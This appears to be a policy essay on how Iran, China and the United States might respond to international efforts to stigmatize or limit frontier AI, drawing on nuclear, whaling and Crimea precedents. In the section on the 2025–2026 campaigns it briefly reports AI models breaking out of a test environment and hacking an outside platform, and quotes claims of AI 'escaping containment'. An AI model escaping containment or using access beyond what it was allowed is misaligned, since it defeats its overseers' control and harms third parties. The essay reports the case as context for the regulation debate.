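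MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024) quotes Khamenei, in translation, as saying that Iran's military and civilian departments already used AI, but that "being end-users is not an advantage". He said that others controlled the technology's deeper layers, and that if Iran failed to develop these itself, a future agency might make it "ask permission to use AI in certain matters" and refuse permission in others. MEMRI translates Middle Eastern media, and its critics accuse it of picking the most damaging passages. But the account by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, carried in Iran News' *Leader Urges Iran's Breakthrough in AI Technologies*, is if anything blunter. In it, Khamenei warned that power-seekers wanted an AI agency to stop other countries from progressing.

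The argument comes almost entirely from the enrichment dispute. Iran's grievance over Eurodif was that a country that only buys fuel depends on whoever makes it, and Khamenei had the same worry about countries that only use AI. His remark about permission resembles his reply to American negotiators in May 2025 that nobody in Iran was waiting for their permission to enrich. The advice to hurry also has a nuclear precedent. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before January 1, 1967, so the countries that tested early kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. A government could conclude from this that it should acquire a technology before the rules are set, even if it did not feel insulted.

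The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't license them. The demands that Iran stop enriching uranium came from governments, acting through the agency's board and the Security Council. Khamenei also exaggerated when he said that others were already preparing an AI agency. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful systems, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. But the final report of Guterres's advisory body on AI, published about three weeks after Khamenei's speech, did not recommend creating one.

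Khamenei was therefore defending AI against an institution that did not exist, and nobody had accused Iran of misusing the technology. If Iran is ever defiant about AI, this will make it harder to blame stigma, because he made the defiant argument before there was any. He objected to foreign regulation, not to regulation in general. In the same speech he complained that cyberspace was "uncontrolled" and wanted the law to govern it within Iran.

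### A small program with large ambitions

Iran's leaders wanted to make the country an AI power well before the speech. In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI, according to *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future. Officials then drew up a roadmap to reach that goal by 2032. It called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and an AI industry worth 12 percent of the economy.

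The government has spent far less than this would require. Reports of its early AI budgets range from about $50 million to $100 million, while the United Arab Emirates has budgeted about $1.2 billion and Saudi Arabia about $2 billion. Iranian institutions have also delayed one another. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which polices the ideology of Iran's universities, reviewed 18,000 documents to ensure that the planned National AI Organization was free of Western influence. The organization opened in July 2024, but by the following March Tasnim was suggesting that the government might dissolve it. Iran's leaders spent far more on enrichment and incurred sanctions for it, although sanctions have also left them with less to spend now.

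Iran has held at least one ceremony for AI like those it held for uranium enrichment. On March 15, 2025, Vice President Hossein Afshin unveiled a national AI platform and described it as a move in a global "war of chips and algorithms". A developer from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which helped build the platform, said it would keep working even if Iran lost its connection to the internet. The platform still had a year of testing ahead, but Afshin said sanctions would come too late because "Iran has already obtained this technology", according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London.

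The scene recalls Ahmadinejad's enrichment ceremony of 2006, but Iran also has practical reasons to want its own platform. Foreign companies can cut off their services at any time. GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, blocked Iranian users in 2019 and did not restore access until 2021, after the US Treasury gave it a license. A system that works without a connection to the outside world also suits a government that has shut down the internet during protests.

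The program is also less independent than Afshin implied. The platform uses an open-source framework, and the Iranian developer Part AI has made Persian models by adapting ones from Meta and Google. Between 1978 and 2022, Iranian AI researchers coauthored more papers with Americans than with scientists from any other foreign country. Iran's leaders can present AI as homegrown, as North Korea's leaders did with the bomb, but many of the engineers must know that it relies partly on foreign work.

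### What the war changed

On April 6, 2026, during the second war, an airstrike hit Sharif University. Hearst's *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* reports that the strike damaged buildings housing an AI center, where staff had spent two years training models in Persian. A student who worked there said it had destroyed most of the equipment. The university's computing center had served more than 3,000 researchers, according to Common Dreams, and the national AI platform depended on the damaged data center.

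Israel had announced that it would strike alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The attackers did not say they were punishing Iran for building AI. Sharif was already under sanctions for its links to Iran's missile program, although the student insisted that the AI center did no military work. If Israel's explanation was sincere, the strike was meant to weaken Iran's armed forces and did not imply that AI itself was shameful.

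Iranian officials nevertheless responded the same way they had responded to attacks on the nuclear program. First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref wrote that Iran's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". The university's president said the enemy did not want Iranians to make progress. Iranians from across the political spectrum were outraged, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). But they were angry about the bombing of the country's most admired engineering school, whose graduates include the first woman to win the Fields Medal in mathematics. They would probably have been as angry if the school had no AI center.

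Officials have since described AI in so many ways that it is hard to see it as a national symbol. Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) reports that in June a vice president placed Iran among the top 12 to 14 countries in creating AI knowledge. That figure may reflect the number of academic papers, since a 2024 index of governments' readiness to use AI ranked Iran 91st of 193. In September, Iran warned that AI could create an "invisible dictatorship" and raised concerns about its use in war, according to Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of 'invisible dictatorship'* (2026). By October, Khamenei's successor was calling for more use of AI in the country's security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). The United States had been using AI in its attacks on Iran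 since February, so fear is enough to explain his request.

In December, Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) reported that the president had recommended AI to make the economy more productive. Khamenei, by contrast, described the nuclear industry in 2023 as a component of state power. A government that talks about AI as a useful tool can more easily bargain over it later. One that warns of AI's dangers might even join a campaign against it, provided the campaign targeted American and Israeli weapons.

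Iran departed furthest from Khamenei's speech on July 31, 2026, when its ambassador in Beijing signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes him offering to help write international rules. Khamenei had feared an agency that could refuse Iran permission. WAICO's published aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, with no mention of inspections or licenses. It is based in Shanghai, and China is friendly to Iran. Iran's leaders seem to care less about whether an international AI body exists than about who runs it and what it can forbid.

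### China: chips, insults and self-reliance

China has much more AI to defend than Iran does. Since October 7, 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It mainly cited the Chinese military's use of such technology. It also mentioned human rights abuses, so the controls carried some moral condemnation. But American officials never argued that building powerful AI was wrong, and they openly wanted the United States to build it first.

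Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Like Schüssel in Austria, Chinese officials appealed to rules that their accusers also claimed to uphold.

They also called for self-reliance, as Khamenei did, but that policy predated the controls. China had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls made self-reliance more urgent. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, never money. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must rely on itself in AI, a policy any government would adopt if a rival controlled its supplies.

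Some ordinary Chinese enjoyed the defiance. In August 2023 Huawei, which was under American sanctions, began selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Internet users shared fake advertisements that presented her as the phone's brand ambassador. The jokes show that people could treat a chip as a victory over the United States, but they are weak evidence of how many people felt that way, because China's censors decide which jokes stay online.

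The best evidence of injured pride is China's reaction to the sale of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened to comply with US export controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was keeping its three best products from China and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

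If that report is right, Chinese officials gave up something useful soon after an insult that had not made China less safe, as reactance theory would predict. But regulators had also summoned Nvidia about possible back doors in the chips, which the company denied existed, and each H20 that Chinese companies went without left more demand for Chinese chips. Lutnick had insulted China as a customer and had not condemned its AI, so even if pride decided the matter, officials were responding to condescension rather than stigma.

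### Copying and renting

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies made an accusation that comes closer to a stigma. They said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The charge marks the companies as cheats, but it condemns only how they obtained capable AI. It also makes capable AI look more desirable, because an accusation of theft implies that the thing taken is valuable. With nuclear weapons and whale meat, critics wanted the condemned state to stop having or producing them, regardless of how it got them.

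Chinese officials had already answered this complaint in private talks that July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. Their answer could be what Rogstad calls evasion, but stigma rejection describes it better, because they denied that distillation was theft rather than defending theft. They also had a reasonable case that there was nothing to excuse, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

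Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. On November 19, 2026, the US government began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a plain denial control. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. China therefore has a practical reason to speed up its chip program, and doing so now would be very weak evidence of pride.

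### China's proposals for the rest of the world

Chinese leaders talk of self-reliance at home and cooperation abroad. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to hold back other countries' AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on making global governance more just and equitable, and said it was stepping up preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

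Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them and reports that Guterres attended. Iran signed two weeks later at a meeting with representatives of Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization is supposed to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", a goal broad enough for almost any government to accept.

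In Chinese speeches, self-reliance and global cooperation are both answers to American control of AI. China would make its own chips so that the United States couldn't cut off its supply. It would also help write the rules for AI, which the United States might otherwise write alone. Cooperation could also benefit China commercially, because countries that work with it on AI are likely customers for its models.

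Of Adler-Nissen's three responses to stigma, stigma rejection fits China best. Chinese officials say they support safe AI and fair rules, deny that Chinese companies have broken any rules, and accuse the United States of breaking them. Such accusations are also part of counter-stigmatization, but Cuba's leaders went further and took pride in being outcasts, while Chinese officials do not boast of distilling American models or building dangerous ones. They want other governments to regard China as a responsible power, and WAICO gives them an audience that does. The fit is loose because Adler-Nissen was describing states whose conduct others already considered shameful, and building frontier AI is not yet considered shameful anywhere.

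### The United States: dominance and the refusal of global control

American officials have rejected international control of AI more bluntly than Chinese or Iranian ones. On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Donald Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

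The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, said that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of those bodies. In September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi the following February. That same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI that writes reports and has no power to regulate. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.

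Kratsios and Khamenei made much the same argument, even though one represented the country with the most advanced AI and the other a country under sanctions. Khamenei thought powerful countries would use an AI agency to keep Iran behind, while the American plan presented international rules as a way for others to slow the leader down. Self-interest can explain the American position without pride, because a country that is ahead in a valuable technology loses more than others from a common limit, and American AI companies would lose money. Kratsios was also not responding to a stigma, since most of the governments he was addressing wanted a part in AI themselves.

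Trump's promise of "dominance" could still make it harder for him to accept limits on AI later, just as Kim Jong Un's talk of irreversible weapons has made it harder for him to disarm. But Trump has changed course on AI before without much trouble. His administration stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

American officials also accept international control when they lead it or when it applies to others. *Winning the Race* called on allies to adopt export controls like the American ones. The day before Kratsios spoke at the UN, Trump proposed there that his administration lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons and use an AI system to verify compliance. The United States might well join an international AI organization if it were based in Washington, as Iran joined one based in Shanghai.

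At the end of 2026 the administration is directing its pressure at China's AI, as the distillation accusation and the November chip rule show. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. Some Republicans also worry about Chinese models that anyone can download, and in November the chairmen of two House committees recommended that the government bar these models from federal contract work and support American open models instead. Such measures would make AI more of a national contest, but they reflect fear of a rival more than resentment of critics.

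Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judges that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress may not welcome international control, however. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. A legislator could support strict American inspection of AI companies for these reasons and still refuse to let foreign inspectors in. A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans.

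### From words to conduct

Officials' past statements are a fairly good guide to what they will say next. Khamenei made a complete argument against an AI inspectorate before anyone had seriously tried to create one, and his successors could use it almost unchanged against a real proposal. Chinese officials would probably call a Western campaign against their AI an attempt to preserve American hegemony, because they have described chip controls that way since 2022.

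Statements are a much worse guide to what governments will do. Iran's leaders called their nuclear program non-negotiable, then accepted limits on it in 2015. Speakers also adjust their words to their listeners. Khamenei was urging a new cabinet to work harder, and Li was speaking at a conference meant to attract other countries when he offered them a share in AI. Neither had to say what he would give up in a negotiation.

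The statements are more useful as a record of what governments said before anyone tried to stigmatize frontier AI. If American or Iranian officials later refuse to open AI laboratories to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, their refusal alone won't prove that condemnation hardened them, because they held the same view in 2024 and 2025. A change in China would be more informative. In his April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi also called for systems to warn of AI's risks and respond to emergencies. If Chinese leaders began to dismiss those risks as a foreign invention soon after a Western campaign against frontier AI, their earlier statements could not explain the change.

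## When stigmatizing frontier AI would provoke defiance

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued since 2023 that moral condemnation could slow the development of advanced AI, and that regulation would fail without it. Enforcing a law ultimately takes police and soldiers willing to use force, and he doubts they would use it for a rule they did not believe in. He notes that chemical weapons and landmines became morally repugnant as well as illegal.

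Miller expects that if building AI became disgraceful, many researchers would move to other well-paid work, investors and suppliers would withdraw, and ordinary people would report secret projects. He thinks AI researchers are easy to shame because they are used to admiration.

People who answered Miller online doubted that a stigma would stick to something so useful. One compared AI to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it grows too large, and thought human cloning was a much easier target because its benefits were uncertain and its techniques specialized, whereas the whole economy needs computing power. Another expected at least one government to treat advanced AI as essential to its security. A third warned that a small movement that calls the majority evil discredits itself, as militant vegans have done. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI and mainly need to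 learn how many others do.

Miller had in mind people condemning AI companies in their own society, above all in the United States, which he then saw as the only country with significant AI development. Chinese companies now also build strong models. Stigma confined to the United States would not affect them, and extending it to China could provoke the kind of defiance seen in Iran and Japan.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

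So far, campaigners have sought to prohibit superintelligence more than to stigmatize it. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 a campaign group published a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, by the Institute's count.

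In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bans. More than 70 British legislators, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support one of these bills and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that his government declined. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

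Some of the language used about frontier AI is already close to stigma. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) accuses AI companies of losing control of products that are "escaping containment and committing crimes". Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Throughout, he blames Silicon Valley rather than the American people.

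### Conditions for defiance

No government has yet tried to make another state an outcast for building frontier AI, so a forecast has to rely on other technologies and practices. Those cases and the survey experiments suggest that condemnation would be most likely to provoke defiance under these conditions:

- The public values the freedom to build the technology. Among the nine whaling states, the three that resisted the moratorium were those where whaling mattered most to people.
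- The accusers are rivals or exempt themselves from the rule. American criticism provoked Chinese respondents, while the same words from the African Union did not.
- The label falls on the nation and not on the act. The Chinese backlash disappeared once respondents learned that the American critic blamed only their government.
- The audience of normals is small. Cuba could wear its stigma with pride because few governments joined the United States in condemning it.
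- Leaders gain at home by resisting. Norway's parliament unanimously endorsed the return to whaling in the face of threatened sanctions and boycotts.
- The program is public. De Klerk could give up secret bombs more easily than Kim Jong Un could give up celebrated ones.
- The accused state has no honorable way back. Iran accepted severe limits in 2015, when it could keep some centrifuges and did not have to confess to anything.

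These conditions affect different stages of a dispute. A valued freedom, a hostile accuser and an insult to the nation make people want to resist. A small audience makes resisting easier. Publicity and the lack of an honorable exit make it hard to stop resisting later, even for leaders who want to.

None of these conditions is necessary for defiance, and meeting one does not guarantee it. Japan defied governments that were mostly its friends, and Libya gave way even though African states had begun to ignore the sanctions against it. Experiments support the conditions about the accuser and the label, but the evidence for the one about publicity comes largely from South Africa. A government that simply wanted the technology would also resist in most of these situations without resenting anyone, so the conditions predict resistance better than they explain it.

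### Russia after 2014: a stigma without enough accusers

The attempt to brand Russia an aggressor after it annexed Crimea shows the role of the audience most clearly. The norm against seizing territory is about as widely accepted as any between states. On March 27, 2014, the UN General Assembly declared the Crimean referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, but 58 states abstained and 24 did not vote. By Rogstad's count, 41 of 43 states in Europe and North America (excluding the former Soviet states grouped with Russia) voted for the resolution, compared with 16 of 47 in Africa and 13 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The resolution did not name Russia, and Rogstad infers that its drafters doubted a direct accusation would pass as easily.

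Few of the abstaining governments defended the annexation. The delegate of St. Vincent and the Grenadines complained of the major powers' double standards, and Botswana's delegate objected to the removal of Ukraine's elected president. Brazil, China, India and South Africa stayed neutral but opposed excluding Russia from that year's G20 summit. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, claimed "a moral and a political victory", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Considers UN Vote on Crimea Annexation a Victory*. He overstated the result, since only ten states sided with Russia, but the abstainers' neutrality was nearly as useful to him as support.

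Rogstad attributes the failure partly to the accusers' own record, above all the invasion of Iraq. Their sanctions were also milder than they could have been, because European companies did a lot of business in Russia. France took until September to cancel the delivery of two warships it had sold to the Russian navy. Rogstad adds that breaking a taboo can be attractive in itself, and that Putin won admirers at home and abroad by doing so.

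Rogstad (2022), in *When Stigmatization Fails*, treats Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year as proof that stigma had not deterred Russia. He mostly blames the accusers, who gathered too small an audience and imposed too little loss, and puts only some of the blame on Russia's counter-stigmatization. The case therefore shows that a state loses little by defying condemnation when the audience is small, not that condemnation provoked the invasion. Russia's leaders had strategic reasons for wanting control of Ukraine, and a larger audience might not have stopped them.

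Russia's example also suggests that a government can choose which accusations to be proud of, and that these need not be the ones that draw the most condemnation. Russia was proudest of rejecting liberal norms on gay rights, although foreign governments had paid fairly little attention to its record there until Russian leaders made the issue central. Critics condemned Russia far more strongly over Crimea, but there its officials mostly insisted that they had obeyed the law.

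The group of states that might stigmatize frontier AI is smaller still. On September 21, 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), urging that AI remain under human control. Just over half of the countries are European. The leaders want mandatory testing before companies release frontier models, and they want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign.

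South Africa and Kazakhstan did sign the call, although both had abstained over Crimea. The text contains no accusation against any country, and the leaders said that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Both of these probably made it easier to sign, as did how little signing committed anyone to do. Kazakhstan has also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so a signature on the call does not mean a government would condemn China.

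An even smaller group has committed the most. In Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, agreed in November to create a common framework for testing frontier models. Some of these governments also want more frontier AI of their own. In September, President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model, according to Jeong's *First Day of the UN General Assembly in New York* (2026). If France condemned others for building frontier AI, they could fairly ask why its own project was different.

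### Three kinds of target

A campaign could target a leading state that helps set international norms, such as the United States, a close rival, such as China, or an already isolated state, such as Iran. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each condition would hold, assuming that American allies led the criticism of the United States and that the United States led the criticism of China and Iran.

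| Condition | United States | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public values the freedom | Divided | Probably | Unclear |
| The accusers are rivals or exempt themselves | Mostly allies, some with AI projects of their own | Yes | Yes |
| The label falls on the nation | Unlikely, because the companies are so prominent | Likely | Very likely |
| The audience is small | Yes | Yes | Larger, but for other reasons than AI |
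| Leaders gain at home | With some voters | Probably | With the regime's supporters |
| The program is public | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| There is no honorable way back | Avoidable | Depends on the terms | Likely |

President Trump's reaction already looks like defiance. The day after the leaders published their call, he told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. But his officials had been saying much the same since 2025.

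Trump was just as harsh with an American critic. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and singled out Amodei by name, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). If Trump reacts this way to critics at home too, foreign condemnation can explain little of his behavior. He gave a simpler reason at the UN, where he said he would not stifle something that will be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

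Other states would struggle to make the United States an outcast in any case. Those most likely to accuse it depend on its military protection, chips and models, so they have reason to criticize it mildly, as the 22 leaders did. American defiance would also probably come from one president and his party more than from the nation as a whole. In the climate experiments, foreign shaming lowered approval even among Republicans, though the effect could be weaker for AI because the United States has made no comparable promise that it could break.

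China is the target most likely to turn an accusation into a national cause. An American campaign against its AI would come from a rival that openly wants to stay ahead. Chinese officials also influence how the news media report accusations, so they could present criticism of one company as contempt for the country. Even so, they would probably begin with stigma rejection, insisting that Chinese AI is safe. The campaign might do early damage to the Chinese scientists and officials who warn about AI's risks, if their warnings started to sound American.

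Pride is not the only obstacle in China, however. Its leaders stayed out of the September call too, although the text accused nobody and countries friendly to China signed it. Avoiding insult may be necessary to win China's agreement, but it was not enough in that case.

States that are already isolated have the strongest wish to defy condemnation but the least ability to build frontier AI. Iran, for example, would lose little standing if it were condemned further. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) predicted that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions. Iran has budgeted far less than that for AI. It could instead download a foreign model and present it as a national achievement. Models only a generation behind the best were often free to download in 2024, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman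 and Piliero, 2024). Stigma might therefore lead Iran to make AI a national symbol without acquiring frontier AI, unless a stronger country supplied the chips.

Beginning with such a state would be a mistake if campaigners later wanted China's agreement, because a rule that governments first used against Iran would look like a weapon against America's enemies. Campaigners might still be tempted to begin there because almost nobody would defend such a state.

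### One limit, announced in two ways

Suppose some governments ban anyone from training a model above a certain size until independent inspectors judge the plan safe. They measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. In 2024, according to Belfield, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Governments meant to raise the threshold over time to cover only the largest models, and a new agreement would probably need a higher one. Under Belfield's proposal, an international agency would check each country's rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

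In one version, the limit applies to every state and company. In the other, the United States and its allies demand it only of China and call Chinese developers reckless. No government has tried either version, so everything below about China's response is inference.

If accusers announced the charge against China alone, the Chinese government would almost certainly call it hegemony. That complaint would be weaker against the universal rule, but still partly justified. If American companies had already trained models above the limit, stopping everyone would preserve their lead, as the NPT did for the early nuclear powers. The rule would look fairer if inspectors also examined the largest existing models, beginning with the American ones.

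State media would have a strong incentive to report an American accusation, and the Chinese public's concern about AI's risks might then fall by a few points, as concern about women's rights did. A limit that came from many countries and applied to everyone would probably have little such effect. The public's reaction is the least certain step, because people may react differently to criticism of a technology they use than to criticism of how their country treats women.

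Other governments would then have to take sides. Many, particularly those that use Chinese models, would probably abstain on a charge against China, as many did over Crimea. More might accept a universal rule. South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the September call, which is a modest sign of that. But accepting inspections is a much bigger commitment than signing a statement, so some would drop out.

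Suppose inspectors then report that a Chinese company is training a model above the limit. Under the universal rule, the government could fine the company and say that it was enforcing its own law. Under the charge against China alone, a fine would seem to admit that the accusers had been right, so the government would be more tempted to deny the violation or celebrate the model. It might also keep inspectors out under either version, because no government likes foreigners in data centers that its armed forces may use. A refusal to admit them would therefore be weak evidence that the government was acting out of pride.

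The two versions would also end differently. Governments could raise a universal threshold for everyone at once, without anyone apologizing. China could escape the charge only if its accusers withdrew it, and American politicians would face a backlash at home for doing that, as they did over the 2015 deal with Iran. An expiry date on any limits would help, since Iranians were much more willing to accept temporary limits than permanent ones.

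Comparing the two versions still exaggerates the effect of stigma, because a limit on China alone would also give American companies an advantage, which even a government unconcerned with its standing would oppose. A fairer test would add a third version in which the limit binds every country, including the United States, but Washington publicly names China as the reason for it. If China accepted the plain universal rule and rejected this one, the insult to its standing would be the likely cause, because the material terms would be the same.

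Belfield's plan carries a similar risk. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. He argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or single countries. Beijing would probably see the plan as a rule that the countries behind it had exempted themselves from.

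### How AI differs from bombs and whales

Private companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A government can therefore restrain a company without condemning its own past decisions, an honorable way out that Kim Jong Un does not have. But the companies are also a powerful interest group, and those that want to avoid limits could present their profits as a national cause, as Japan's Fisheries Agency did with its budget.

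At the moment, the heads of some of the largest American companies are asking for some limits on AI, which makes it harder for a president to dismiss limits as a foreign plot. The day after Trump's speech, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, according to Aguirre. But the companies also have a commercial interest, since rules that apply to everyone would bind their competitors too.

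AI is also part of ordinary people's lives in a way that enrichment and whaling have not been in recent decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, while most Japanese who supported whaling did not eat whale. People therefore have more reason to feel reactance at a ban on AI. But a limit on training larger models would take away nothing they already have, and Aguirre says he wants controllable AI tools. The public may not notice that distinction during a moral campaign.

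Critics of nuclear technology can accept the reactor and condemn the bomb, but Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no comparable boundary, since a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A stigma meant for the most dangerous models could therefore spread to AI in general, giving ordinary users their own reason to defend it. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about how states use AI, such as limits on using it to influence foreign publics.

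A state would find it harder to hide the training of a frontier AI model than the finished model. Belfield argues that training takes enormous, expensive data centers and chips from a few suppliers, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He notes that many steps in making the chips involve one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Finished models are much harder to control because they are files that anyone can copy.

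A developer with more time needs fewer chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. With 10,000 chips, the same work takes nine to ten months but fits in a much smaller building. Belfield acknowledges that his approach would be less useful if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

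A government that can hide its work can deny everything and continue, as South Africa did, instead of giving the work up or displaying it publicly. Secrecy might make the program easier to abandon later, but nobody outside could check whether it was safe. Stigmatizing frontier AI could therefore avoid provoking open defiance and still make the technology more dangerous by leading governments to develop it in secret.

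The difference that most favors the campaigners is that the public is uneasy about AI, while Norwegians and Icelanders were not uneasy about whaling when foreigners began to press them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent agreed with the call for prohibition and 5 percent supported the current approach. The institute has a stake in the result, but the gap is wide.

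As with landmines in Japan, foreign pressure would work better alongside a strong domestic group, and Britain already has one in Parliament. But if a rival government took up the same cause, the group's members could look disloyal, as Japanese opponents of whaling did. In the United States, party loyalty is probably a greater danger than national pride. At the UN, Trump compared people who warn about AI with those who warned about global warming, whom many of his voters already distrust.

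### Shaming companies and researchers instead

Campaigners could try to avoid provoking national pride by shaming particular people and companies. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that stigmatizing elites has a strong record as part of international sanctions. Alexander Cooley and Brooke Harrington make a similar case about Russian oligarchs in an essay quoted in the Harriman Institute's *Alexander Cooley in Foreign Affairs* (2022). They argue that expulsion by one's peers can irreversibly damage a reputation, and that shaming the oligarchs helped to weaken Putin, but any such effect was not enough to end the war.

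The oligarchs were vulnerable because they had homes, money and friends in the countries that condemned them. AI researchers in California or London also live among their critics, so Miller's proposal might work there. Criticism from colleagues or fellow citizens is hard to portray as an attack on the nation. The closest precedent is the Japanese aquariums that agreed to stop buying dolphins from the Taiji hunt under pressure from their own profession.

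The same tactic would be less reliable across a border. A Chinese engineer whom American campaigners call reckless loses little unless she wants to work or publish abroad, and she may gain respect at home, as North Korea's rocket scientists did. Some Chinese people treated Huawei's phone as a national victory, although the company is private. A foreign company's government partly determines whether it counts as a private firm or a national champion, so accusers can't be sure that their target will continue to count as a private firm.

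Aguirre's proposal to shut unsafe companies out of markets relies less on shame. Exclusion would cost a company money even if its leaders felt no shame, and governments could apply it to companies from any country. But if nearly all the excluded companies were Chinese, China would probably treat the policy as another trade restriction, regardless of the safety test results.

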